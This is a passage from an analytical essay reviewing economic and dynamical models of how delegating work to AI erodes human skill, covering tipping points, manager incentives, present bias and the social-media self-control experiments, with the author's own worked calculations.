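| Partial delegation, long-run loss | Entry-level financial analysis | 1.0 | 1 | 12.5% | 0.98 |
| Full delegation, long-run loss | Customer service scripting | 1.1 | 0.15 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Partial delegation, long-run gain | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI | 1.5 | 1 | 37.5% | 1.05 |
| Full delegation, long-run gain | Data entry | 3.0 | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |

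With g = 1, the buyer starts delegating when A passes 0.75, and the long-run loss disappears when A passes 1.25. Between these thresholds, AI is good enough to use but too weak to make up for the skill it displaces. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) rebuilt the model and got the same two thresholds.

This makes steady-state loss look like a stage that people pass through, since A tends to rise as AI improves. Caosun and Aral treat A and b as fixed, but they acknowledge that better models can push a job towards full delegation with a gain. They also warn that users check a tool's work less as they get used to it, which lowers b and can turn a long-run gain into a loss. The model also assumes that AI use always reduces skill, so it leaves out cases such as a programmer who delegates routine code and may get better at designing systems as a result.

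Rising A is less comforting if the concern is control. In the last row of the table, output doubles while unaided skill falls to zero. Because the model measures welfare by output, this ranks as the best of the five results. A firm whose staff could no longer judge any of its purchases would look successful until someone needed to overrule the AI.

### Why informed people cannot regret it

Caosun and Aral prove that a worker who chooses their own AI use, and cares only about their own output, is never worse off than without AI. The worker can always delegate nothing, which gives the same total output as having no AI, so any other plan they choose must be worth at least as much to them. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument because it infers what people prefer from what they choose.

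Delegating to AI does eventually leave the buyer worse off than if they had never started. After ten years, the buyer in the example can look forward to output worth 9.86, compared with 10 if they had never delegated. But giving up AI at that point would be worth only 9.70, because the buyer would have to work with reduced skill while relearning. The buyer would therefore keep delegating, and would have made the same decision at every point along the way.

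The argument is sound, but it assumes that the person foresees the loss of skill, discounts the future at a rate they would stand by, and makes the decision themselves. Many professionals do see the risk. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they worry about losing skills by relying too much on AI. In Caosun and Aral's model, that awareness alone wouldn't stop them from adopting AI, since the decision-maker has full information and adopts it anyway. But the survey figures don't show whether these workers think the trade is worth it, or whether they had a say in it.

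### When a manager decides

Many workers don't choose how much to delegate. A firm can require AI use directly, or set targets that nobody could meet without it. The manager who sets the target may have changed jobs by the time the workers' skill is gone.

Caosun and Aral compare a worker planning a ten-year career (r = 0.1) with a manager who expects to stay three years (r = 0.33). Both act rationally and know what will happen. They set A = 0.8, b = 1.3, k = 0.3 and S̄ = 1. In the long run, the worker would delegate 14% of the work and keep a skill of 0.86. The manager would have the worker delegate 26%, and the worker's skill would settle at 0.75.

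They call it the augmentation trap when the decision-maker's policy leaves the worker worse off, over their whole career and by their own discount rate, than if AI had never arrived. Their example does not quite reach that point. Their paper doesn't report the worker's totals, but solving the equations with g = 1 gives the following:

| Who decides | Long-run skill | Worker's discounted output |
| --- | --- | --- |
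| Nobody uses AI | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Worker (r = 0.1) | 0.86 | 10.25 |
| Manager (r = 0.33) | 0.75 | 10.07 |
| More impatient manager (r = 0.5) | 0.70 | 9.91 |

The manager who expects to stay three years eliminates about 70% of the worker's gain from AI, but the worker is still slightly better off. The trap begins at a discount rate of about 0.4, or an expected stay of two and a half years.

The trap begins much sooner if skill has any value outside the job. Caosun and Aral add a payoff that the worker gets from skill and the firm ignores, such as being able to find another employer, work on side projects or understand things. In the example, this payoff needs to be worth only about 4% of full unaided output for the three-year manager to put the worker in the trap, which seems a low bar for most skilled work. This argument is more persuasive than the one from impatience alone because it doesn't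 require an unusually short-sighted manager.

The worker's loss is an externality, because the manager doesn't take all of it into account. The trap is not a habit here either. With b = 1.3, losing skill makes AI less useful, so even the impatient manager assigns less of it as the worker's skill declines.

### Workers who can leave

If workers value their skills, they might move to employers who let them practise, and firms that wanted to keep them would have to respond. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model this possibility in *Managing the Human Fallback*. Their setting differs from Caosun and Aral's in that the AI sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the job alone, and the workers in question are worse than the AI when it functions. Involving such a worker lowers output today, so a firm does it only for the sake of future skill.

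Singh and colleagues start with a single firm whose workers cannot leave. The firm wants a fallback for when the AI fails, and it involves its least-skilled workers most. They learn more from the same amount of practice because they have more left to learn. Improving their skill also adds less to the wage bill, because the model assumes that wages rise faster at higher levels of skill. Once a worker is good enough to take over when the AI fails, the firm has no reason to train them further. If the firm expects the AI to become more reliable, it gives its workers the same amount of practice or less, because it will need them less often. A more capable AI doesn't change how much practice they get, because the AI's output when it works doesn't depend on the worker's skill.

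Now suppose two identical firms both pay the going wage for each skill level. Workers choose between them partly by how much each job will raise their future wages. This gives each firm a new reason to offer practice, especially to workers just below the AI's level, because involving them sacrifices little output and a little extra skill raises their future wages a lot. Workers' ability to leave can therefore shift practice from the least skilled to the most skilled. Singh and colleagues prove this for the second and final period of their model, and only for workers above a certain skill level.

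Mobility can also reduce practice for everyone. A firm pays to train a worker now, but a rival may get the benefit. If workers don't care much about which job builds more skill, Singh and colleagues show that firms offer no more practice than the single firm would, and usually less. In one of their numerical examples with two identical firms, one trains its workers fully and earns 7.47 per worker, while the other trains nobody, hires from the same pool and earns 7.73.

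The threat of leaving is therefore an uneven check on impatient managers. It works best for people who are already skilled and pay attention to what a job will teach them. It protects a junior buyer less, although the junior has the most to learn. Singh and colleagues keep wages standardised in their main analysis, but report that the main results also hold numerically when firms can offer bonuses.

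### Do workers split into the skilled and the deskilled?

Caosun and Aral argue that when b is below 1, which makes delegation a habit, workers who start on opposite sides of a skill threshold can end up at opposite extremes. A worker who starts below it delegates heavily, loses skill and so delegates even more, until no skill is left. One who starts above it practises, needs the AI less and eventually reaches full potential. In their example, with A = 2.5, b = 0.3, S̄ = 5, g = 1 and k = r = 0.1, they put the threshold at a skill of 1.67.

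This is the tipping point from the rational-addiction model. Translated into Caosun and Aral's terms, Becker and Murphy's test says that a steady state between the extremes is unstable when

(1 − b)S̄ > 2g(r + k)/(r + 2k)

This condition is easier to satisfy when g is small. With S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1, a tool with g = 1 would need b below −0.14, which means it would have to work less well for more skilled users. With g = 0.15, any b below 0.83 is enough. Tools that stay useful as people delegate more of their work are therefore the most likely to have tipping points, and a general assistant may well be one of them.

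Caosun and Aral's example passes the test, with 3.5 on the left side and 1.33 on the right. But the threshold of 1.67 is wrong for the informed worker they describe, because it comes from giving future skill no weight. A worker who looks only at today's output delegates until delegating slightly more would add nothing to it, which means 2.5 − 0.7s − 2a = 0, or a = 1.25 − 0.35s. Skill stays constant when s = 5(1 − a). Substituting the first equation into the second gives s = 1.25/0.75, which is 1.67.

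A worker with r = 0.1 does care about the future. For someone who works unaided, a unit of skill is worth 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5. Delegating everything destroys 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units of skill a year, a loss worth 2.5. The first bit of delegation adds 2.5 − 0.7s to output today, which is never more than 2.5, so this worker would not delegate at any level of skill. Even a complete beginner gets more in total from practising (25) than from delegating everything (15). Everyone ends up fully skilled, and there is no split.

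The published formula couldn't have produced the right answer here because it requires the square root of a quantity that Caosun and Aral call D, which is −0.12 in this example. They say that the formula fails when D is negative, and that workers then go to one extreme or the other depending on where they start. In this example, however, all workers go to the same extreme. The problem is in the April 2026 version, which Catrinescu says has since been revised.

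A split does appear if the person deciding is impatient enough. At the three-year manager's rate of 0.33, the same example has a threshold of about 0.24, on a scale where full skill is 5. A new recruit with a skill of 0.2 would then reach full skill if they made their own choices, but fall to zero under the manager. So Caosun and Aral are right that a modest difference in patience can decide whether someone ever learns a job. Among people who plan ahead, however, only near-beginners are at risk in this example. The threshold of 1.67, a third of the way to full skill, applies only to workers or managers who look no further than today's output.

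## What happens when people simply rely on whatever worked best so far?

Few people work out how an assistant will affect their skill over a career. Many rely on it more if its last few answers were better than their own. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models people who choose this way. They can end up at either extreme of skill whenever the AI is better than a complete novice and worse than a perfect expert, whereas Caosun and Aral's forward-looking workers split into the skilled and the deskilled only under special conditions.

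### Skill and delegation together

In the model, a person faces a long run of similar tasks. The person's skill, s, and the AI's skill, q, both range from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work. The average error is the square of one minus skill, so a person with a skill of 0.4 has an average error of 0.36, and an AI with a skill of 0.5 has an average error of 0.25.

The first equation describes how skill changes:

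ds/dt = s(1 − s)[(1 − a)(1 − s) − f·a·s]

Practicing the tasks a person keeps (1 − a) raises skill, and does so faster when there is more left to learn. Delegation lowers skill, and f sets how strongly. The factor s(1 − s) keeps skill between 0 and 1 and slows change near either limit.

The second describes how the delegated share changes:

da/dt = v·a(1 − a)[(1 − s)² − (1 − q)²]

The bracket is the person's average error minus the AI's. The person delegates more when their error is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller, and v is the speed of this adjustment. People in the model don't consider how delegating will affect their skill.

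Suppose a manager fixes the delegated share, a, at one third. With Huang and Vishnoi's default of f = 2, skill then settles at 0.5, whether the person began as a near-novice or an expert. Each fixed share leads to a single skill level, (1 − a)/(1 − a + f·a), which is lower when the person delegates more and practices less. Delegating a fifth of the work, for example, leads to a skill of 0.67.

In this version, people adjust how much they delegate, and the AI's skill is 0.5. A person with a skill of 0.5 who delegates a third of their work is in balance, because their work is as good as the AI's, which gives them no reason to change, and their practice exactly offsets their forgetting. If they delegate slightly more, their skill slips below 0.5, the AI starts to look better, and they delegate even more. If they delegate slightly less, they become better than the AI and gradually stop using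 it. The only lasting outcomes are full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. A boundary through the balance point separates the starting points that lead to each outcome.

The outcomes are this extreme partly because of how Huang and Vishnoi model the work. For someone who ignores the future, the tipping-point condition from Caosun and Aral's model simplifies to (1 − b)S̄ > 2g, where b is how much the AI's value depends on the user's skill and g is how quickly extra delegation loses value. Huang and Vishnoi in effect set b and g to zero, so the condition always holds. Real jobs contain some tasks that AI does badly, and a buyer who learned to keep those tasks might settle at partial delegation. Huang and Vishnoi also try a version where the AI's quality varies between tasks, but people in it still delegate at random and never learn which tasks to keep.

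In another of their variants, the AI's output depends partly on the user's skill, and the same two outcomes still occur. But they leave out values of b above 1, where losing skill leads people to practice again.

### Why beginners tip first, and why better AI tips more people

The table shows how much a person can delegate at the start without ending up delegating everything. The figures are new calculations from Huang and Vishnoi's equations, using their default values of f = 2 and v = 3.

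| Starting skill | Tipping share, AI skill 0.5 | Tipping share, AI skill 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 7% | Under 1% |
| 0.3 | 15% | About 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 11% |

A beginner needs to become better than the AI before they delegate so much work that they stop improving. The further behind they start, the longer this takes, and the more clearly every comparison favours the AI in the meantime. If the AI has a skill of 0.5, a junior buyer who starts at 0.2 and delegates a tenth of their work will not overtake it in time, while a colleague who starts at 0.5 and delegates a fifth will. Experts are safer, but someone with a skill of 0.8 who already delegates most of their work can still fall below the AI's level before they have cut back enough.

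With a better AI, people have to reach a higher skill level before their own work looks better than the AI's. The colleague who could safely delegate a fifth of the work to the weaker AI would tip with the stronger one. Huang and Vishnoi prove that anyone who starts with less than perfect skill and delegates at all would tip at some level of AI skill short of perfection.

In these equations, delegation depends on how good people think the AI is. If a buyer believes that an AI with a skill of 0.5 has a skill of 0.8, the right-hand column of the table applies, although the buyer gets only the weaker AI's work. Overselling an assistant could therefore increase dependence as much as improving it would, without making its work any better.

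### How early gains hide the loss

In Huang and Vishnoi's default case, a person with a skill of 0.4 starts by delegating 30% of their work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. This case lies just on the wrong side of the boundary. The table compares this person with an otherwise identical person who has no AI. The error with AI covers both kept and delegated tasks, and the model's time units don't correspond to any particular number of weeks.

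| Time | Share delegated | Skill with AI | Error with AI | Twin's skill | Twin's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Long run | 100% | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The twin without AI pulls ahead almost at once, but real users have no twin to compare themselves with. The person with AI never does worse than on the first day. Even their unaided skill improves for a while, because they still do most tasks themselves. By the time that skill has fallen back to 0.4, they are delegating about half of their work. A better AI lengthens the period of apparent gain, because the twin needs more practice to catch up with the AI.

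Huang and Vishnoi have not fitted the model to real people, and their one worked calibration uses invented data. They say the mechanism would be in doubt if people on opposite sides of the estimated boundary did not diverge, or if a stronger AI did not lower the boundary.

### When everyone's work looks the same

AI-assisted work may lose value when everyone produces it, which could stop people from tipping. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* includes this effect in a model of a population where people copy whoever seems to be doing well. Suppose unaided work is worth 1 from a fully skilled person and nothing from an unskilled one, while AI-assisted work is worth 0.6, minus 0.25 times the share of people using AI. If nobody uses AI and everyone is fully skilled, unaided work is worth 1 and AI-assisted work 0.6. If everybody uses AI and has lost their skill, AI-assisted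 work is worth 0.35 and unaided work nothing. Both situations can last. But if the penalty were above 1 instead of 0.25, it would outweigh the loss of skill, and only one outcome would be stable.

This probably matters for essays and designs, where people pay for originality. It should matter much less for choosing suppliers, since a correct answer is still correct when others have it too.

In the same model, the population can divide into experts and people who depend on AI. This can happen if people rarely change how they work, because those who still work alone stay skilled and have little reason to start relying on AI.

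### A threshold at 0.85?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use similar equations to reach a more alarming conclusion, which is that human skill collapses once AI capability passes a particular level. In the notation used here, their equations are

ds/dt = α(s + 0.01)(1 − s)(1 − a) − β·s·a

da/dt = a(1 − a)[γ(q − s) + δ·ā]

People learn at rate α and forget at rate β. They delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond. The average share that people delegate, ā, also influences them, and δ is the strength of this social pressure. The 0.01 lets someone with no skill relearn, though very slowly.

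Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 steps, with small random shocks and the AI unavailable 5% of the time. They tried 50 levels of AI capability between 0.50 and 0.99 and ran each 50 times. When AI capability was below 0.80, people's average skill stayed above 0.80. Average skill ended at 0.594 with a capability of 0.85, 0.162 with 0.90, and 0.045 with 0.95. It fell most steeply at a capability of about 0.85. They named the result after a paradox in ecology, in which a richer food supply for prey can destabilise both prey and predator populations.

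The threshold of 0.85 depends on where people begin, as it does in Huang and Vishnoi's model. The simulated people all start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their work. In the equations, full skill with no delegation stays stable until AI capability reaches 1. Park and colleagues explain the lower threshold by random shocks, which push people over the boundary early. But even without shocks, the two equations lead to almost complete delegation within 30 steps at a capability of 0.90, given the simulation's rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5) and starting point. Novices would tip at a lower capability, and experts who barely used AI would tip at a higher one.

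When Park and colleagues varied the other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92. This suggests that those settings have little effect on the threshold, but it doesn't test the starting point. Their baseline also assumes that AI can do 70% of cognitive tasks, and the published equations don't show where this figure enters.

### Does the calibration support it?

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate, β, for exam performance, endoscopy, navigation and flying. For each, they took one reported decline and chose the β that reproduces it. For example, a 17% drop after four sessions gives β = −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. One free number can always match one data point, so the fits could not have failed, as they acknowledge. Two of the declines are also rough conversions. The 38% for pilots is the share who failed a task, not a 38% loss of skill, and the 30%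 for navigation comes from a correlation.

The learning rate is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues fixed α at 1 for these fits but used 0.05 in the simulation. Their skill equation implies that a person who always delegated half of their work would settle at a skill of about 0.95 with the exam figures (α = 1, β = 0.047), but about 0.41 with the simulation's rates. The four areas therefore don't support the simulated collapse, which relies on people learning far more slowly.

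The main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international assessment of 15-year-olds. It fits the model to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Three shared parameters explained 94.6% of the variation, but countries' scores differ far more from one another than they change over time. Those parameters could hardly explain why Finland starts so far above Indonesia, so each country's curve presumably starts from its own first score. If so, a model that predicted no change would also do well. The comparison with rival models would be unfair too, because it penalizes the exponential model for having a separate starting level for each country.

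Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation, since a student can go online to watch a lesson or to avoid doing homework. Adoption rose almost everywhere over these years, so anything else that changed steadily could produce a similar fit.

Newer results do little to settle the question. The OECD average in mathematics was 463 in 2025, 9 points lower than in 2022, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. In 2025, 46% of students in OECD countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries between 2015 and 2025, but by only 8 elsewhere. That fits the idea that more connected countries lose more, but the timing fits badly. The OECD average fell by 11 points in the 15 years to 2018,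 while most people were getting online, and by 26 in the next seven, which included the pandemic. And Singapore, one of the most connected places in the world, still scored 563.

To measure AI capability, Park and colleagues divided AI test scores by expert human scores and averaged the ratios over a general-knowledge test, a programming test, and the US medical licensing and bar exams. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, GPT-4 scored 0.86, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, scored 0.96. On this measure, AI crossed the threshold in March 2023. That conclusion depends on a single exam, since a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar result would lower its average to 0.83. Passing an exam is also different from doing the job, and nothing in the model shows that an AI with a ratio of 0.86 does 86% as well at work as a fully competent person. The ratios are capped at 1, so they cannot show when an AI is better than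 the experts.

Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they describe as a hypothesis. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, likewise call irreversible decline caused by AI a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question.

### What the models leave out

In both models, delegation mainly means lost practice, but people can also learn from an AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi allow for this in an extension where studying the AI's output pulls a person's skill towards the AI's level. Someone who delegates everything then keeps some skill. If the AI's skill is 0.5 and learning is half as strong as forgetting, their skill settles at about 0.17. But this kind of learning can never raise a person's skill above the AI's, and it lowers the skill of anyone who is already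 better. The model therefore leaves out cases such as a programmer who sees a new technique in the AI's code and then improves on it.

People might also use the time they save to become good at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When people delegated the first and put all the freed time into the second, their average skill rose slightly above the starting level. Both skills collapsed when the AI was good at both. They conclude that specialising only delays the problem. This follows if the set of useful skills is fixed, but new tools have often created work that nobody did before, such as checking or directing the tools.

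Jolakoski and colleagues model two broad abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge, and allow AI to strengthen or weaken either one. In some conditions, a healthy level of both is stable, but that stable level can disappear if AI reduces how much reasoning adds to knowledge. The outcome depends on parameters that nobody has measured.

The model's most important omission may be tasks where AI will always be better than people. Long-run losses are guaranteed in Huang and Vishnoi's model because anyone who keeps practising reaches perfection and the AI never does, so the twin eventually beats the AI. If the AI reached perfection too, everyone who delegated at all would end up with no skill, but their work would be as good as the twin's. Huang and Vishnoi note that the "error" can include time and effort, which makes a lasting AI advantage more likely, because for many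 tasks no amount of practice will make a person as quick as software.

### Does low skill matter if the AI keeps working?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person with no skill does exactly as well as the AI. Compared with someone who practised to perfection, they lose only the AI's average error, which is 0.25 for an AI skill of 0.5, 0.04 for 0.8 and 0.0025 for 0.95. So a better AI makes people more likely to become dependent but also reduces how much they lose by it. Huang and Vishnoi emphasise the first effect, but both follow from the same equations. If the AI never fails and output is all that matters, there is little reason to worry about the most capable systems.

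Even rare AI outages can greatly increase the average error. If an AI with a skill of 0.95 is unavailable for 1% of tasks, and a person with no skill gets those completely wrong, the average error rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0125. The outages then account for four-fifths of the error. This is more acceptable for tasks that can wait until the AI is available again, such as choosing a supplier, than for tasks that can't, such as landing a plane.

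Keeping people skilled doesn't automatically improve results while the AI is working. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated people working with AI and found that the pair did no better than the better partner alone, even with skill loss removed completely. They found a gain only when they changed the model so that the person's skill contributed directly to the joint output. A firm that trains its buyers but accepts every AI ranking would therefore benefit from their skill only if the AI failed.

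Human control depends partly on someone noticing if the AI gets worse. Huang and Vishnoi assume that an outside evaluator, such as a teacher, scores both the person's work and the AI's. Those scores lead people back to their own judgement when the AI does worse than they do. If the evaluators also rely on the AI, people may never get that signal to switch back.

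## What changes if people have limited self-control?

People can know what AI does to their skills and still delegate more than they meant to. They often plan to do the next report themselves and then hand it to the assistant when the deadline comes. Neither Caosun and Aral's model nor Huang and Vishnoi's captures this, because the buyer in the first makes a plan and keeps to it for life, and the people in the second never plan.

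Economists usually explain limited self-control with present bias, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In the simplest version, a person multiplies every later cost and benefit by a weight, w, below 1, on top of ordinary discounting.

Suppose that comparing Friday's quotes unaided would take a buyer 10 units of effort and bring 12 units of benefit later by keeping the buyer good at comparing quotes. On Monday, with w = 0.7, the effort counts as 7 and the benefit as 8.4, so the buyer decides to do the work. On Friday the effort is immediate and counts as 10, while the benefit still counts as 8.4, so the buyer asks the assistant instead, despite having learned nothing new since Monday. Someone who was merely impatient might also have used the assistant, but would already have planned on Monday to use it.

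Economists call people who foresee their own limited self-control sophisticated and people who don't naive. A sophisticated buyer might promise a colleague on Monday to show them the handwritten comparison. A naive buyer expects next Friday to be different and sees no need for a promise. But foresight doesn't always help, because a buyer who expects to give in every week from now on may see little point in practising this week.

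### The part of the cost that people ignore

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model of addiction. Past smoking still builds a habit stock, and smokers still look ahead, but they no longer give future harm its full weight. In the earlier example, each unit of a good does $4 of later harm. With a weight of w = 0.7, a person counts only $2.80 of it. The other $1.20 is an internality, because the person would have counted it if they had decided in advance.

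The harm that people neglect can be large. Using standard values of a life, Gruber and Köszegi estimate that smokers do themselves around $30 of harm per pack, about a hundred times their estimate of the harm to others. A smoker who ignored only a tenth of the harm to themselves would neglect $3 per pack.

Gruber and Köszegi also ran a better test of whether smokers look ahead. Becker and colleagues used yearly data, so their test required smokers to foresee next year's prices, but American states had enacted only 8 of 160 tax rises a year or more in advance. Gruber and Köszegi looked at the months after a state enacted a tax rise but before it took effect. Cigarette sales rose in those months, presumably because people stocked up, but smoking itself fell, according to birth records in which mothers report how much they smoke. An announced price rise of 10% cut smoking by roughly 1.5% to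 2% before the price changed. New mothers aren't typical smokers, but this is stronger evidence of foresight than the yearly data.

Present-biased smokers would cut back in advance too, so the evidence for present bias has to come from elsewhere, and it is suggestive at best. In one American survey, 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of them had quit five years later. The average smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week. Becker and Murphy regard failed attempts as experiments, but Gruber and Köszegi find it hard to believe that smokers learn so slowly.

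Present bias also invalidates Caosun and Aral's proof that workers who choose their own AI use cannot end up worse off than without it. The table adds present bias to their model for the earlier buyer with A = b = g = S̄ = 1, k = 0.3 and r = 0.1. This calculation is new. The buyer now delegates until the gain today, 1 − 2a, falls to 0.75w instead of 0.75.

| Weight on the future, w | Share delegated | Long-run output | Total discounted output |
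| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0% | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 (no present bias) | 12.5% | 0.98 | 10.16 |
| 0.7 | 24% | 0.94 | 10.03 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.90 | 9.80 |

The last column uses only the ordinary discount rate, which is how the buyer would judge each path in advance. If w is below two-thirds, the buyer would have been better off without AI, even though they chose to use it. A naive buyer with w = 0.5 adopts the assistant, expecting to delegate an eighth of the work from tomorrow onwards, while a sophisticated buyer would prefer not to have access to it.

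This example has no habit because b = 1. When b is below 1, present bias should also make habits easier to form, because the person ignores some of their future downsides.

### Finding out too late

Regret can also come from bad luck. In *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret*, Orphanides and Zervos (1995) assume that people are fully rational but don't know how prone they are to addiction. They can find out only by trying the good. Most people who try it turn out not to be prone to addiction. Some discover that they are prone while their habit stock is still low, and stop. Others discover it only when stopping would leave them worse off than continuing.

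Suppose regular use of an assistant has a benefit of 2 for the nine people in ten who can stop whenever they like, and a harm of 10 for the one who can't. These numbers are invented. Trying the assistant is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 on average, so it makes sense for everyone to try it, even though one in ten will regret it. This problem may be worse for delegation than for smoking or drinking, because people find out how much skill they have lost only when they work without the assistant, which heavy users rarely do.

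Learning cannot account for all regret. Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, point out that addicts call past choices mistakes even when they have learned nothing since, and sometimes call a choice a mistake while making it. In their theory, familiar cues can push a person into a "hot" state in which they take the drug regardless of what they would prefer on reflection, and past use makes such states more likely. If delegation worked like this, a button offering to draft a reply might have more influence on whether a user delegates than anything the user believes about their own skills.

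### Paying people to put down their phones

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, measured habit and self-control separately in a field experiment on social media. In spring 2020 they recruited American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The main sample is the 1,933 people who completed the study. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

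To measure habit, the researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants and paid them $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks, up to $150. To measure self-control, they separately gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. New limits took effect the next day, so people could not change them in the moment. Most could still extend a limit, though some had to wait before the extension began.

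The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the people who had received them still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This is good evidence of a habit, because the payments were assigned at random.

The participants understood that using less now would lead them to use less later, but they mostly failed to act on it. They had heard about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting back early would have made the paid weeks easier. Allcott and colleagues calculate that fully forward-looking people would have cut 16 minutes a day. In the second half of those three weeks, participants cut about 2 minutes a day. Yet when the researchers asked them to predict their use after the payments ended, their answers closely matched what happened.

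The limits alone, without any payment, reduced use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps. By the last three weeks, 78% of those with the tool still had limits tight enough to affect them. On average, people would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Like the drinkers who take disulfiram, they wanted to restrict their later choices. Participants also seem to have been slightly naive. Those with neither payments nor limits kept underestimating their future use by about 4%, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent average.

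The best-known result, which comes from combining the two treatments in a model, is that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In the first three weeks, the limits cut use by about 24 minutes a day, which Allcott and colleagues treat as the direct effect of weak self-control. Their estimates imply that each extra minute of daily use, if it continues, eventually adds another 0.49 minutes through the habit stock, which adds another 0.24, and so on. Habit therefore roughly doubles the total effect to 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes of daily use.

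Allcott and colleagues did not observe this doubling in their experiment. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks as people's habits faded, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have weakened. On the other hand, they treat the limits as a complete cure for weak self-control, which probably makes the estimate too low. The participants were volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and the surveys guided them through choosing their limits. When the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble American adults, the estimate rose.

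The effect also varies widely around the 48-minute average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that weak self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also stress that people can overuse a product and still benefit greatly from it. They estimate the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, which is small compared with most estimates of what social media is worth to its users.

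### Is an assistant more like Facebook or a map?

Applying the 31% to AI would be a mistake. The same participants wanted to cut their Facebook use by 22% on average, but did not want to change how much they used maps or email. Asking an assistant for a train connection is probably like using a map, while having it write to a friend when you meant to do so yourself may be closer to using Facebook. We cannot tell from the experiment how much delegation is of each kind.

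The temptation also differs, because social media offers something pleasant to do while an assistant removes something unpleasant. A person who loses an hour to Facebook can see that the hour has gone, whereas a person who delegates a report finishes early and loses only a little skill. So people might ask for fewer limits on AI than on social media even if AI were doing them more harm. At work, the employer may have decided how much AI they use, in which case their self-control matters little.

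The method would work well for studying AI delegation. A firm could pay randomly chosen staff to work without AI for three weeks and see whether they delegated less after the payments ended. A lasting fall in delegation would be evidence of a habit, though researchers would also have to test people's unaided work to find out whether the cause was recovered skill or a broken routine.

People predicted their habit correctly but ignored it, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI delegation. If AI users resemble these participants, they could accept a warning about delegating too much and still carry on as before. Many discussions of AI and skill assume instead that people delegate too much because nobody has warned them.

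### The cost of an assistant that nobody uses

In all of these models, AI affects people only if they use it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, argue that its mere availability can also do harm, because resisting temptation takes effort. They describe a junior researcher who chooses between a short project, which yields 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long one, which yields more but only in the next period. AI raises an unskilled researcher's chance of success, but the researcher can become skilled only by working without it. Once skilled, the researcher is certain to succeed.

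Choosing a project with a lower payoff today carries a self-control cost equal to a constant times the square of the payoff forgone. The payoff forgone is the highest payoff available today from any option minus the chosen project's expected payoff today. It is largest for long projects because they yield nothing today.

Suppose the researcher succeeds with probability 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI, the long project is worth 1.5 after discounting, and the self-control constant is 0.6. Without AI, the best immediate payoff is 0.4. The short project is worth 0.4, and the long one is worth

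0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.504

so the researcher chooses the long project. Once AI is available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. A researcher who still works alone now has to resist that as well, so the two projects are worth

short: 0.4 − 0.6 × (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.304

long: 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.216

The researcher who works alone now prefers the short project. Fudenberg and Levine call this a reversal, because AI has changed the choice between two projects even though neither uses it.

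Reversal happens only if the researcher decides to work alone. Using AI on the long project is worth 0.816 per period but leaves the researcher unskilled forever. Working alone is worth 0.304 now and 1 in every later period, since a skilled researcher can earn 1 from short projects. If the long project's discounted payoff stays at 1.5, working alone is better when the discount factor (the value today of one unit next period) is above about 0.74. A patient researcher therefore declines AI, does a short project and loses 0.2 in the first period compared with a world without AI. The researcher still becomes skilled, because any unaided work builds skill in this model.

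Fudenberg and Levine identify four effects in all:

| Effect | What an unskilled researcher does without AI | What the same researcher does once AI is available | Favoured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blowing off | Long project, alone | Uses AI for the long project and learns nothing | Impatience |
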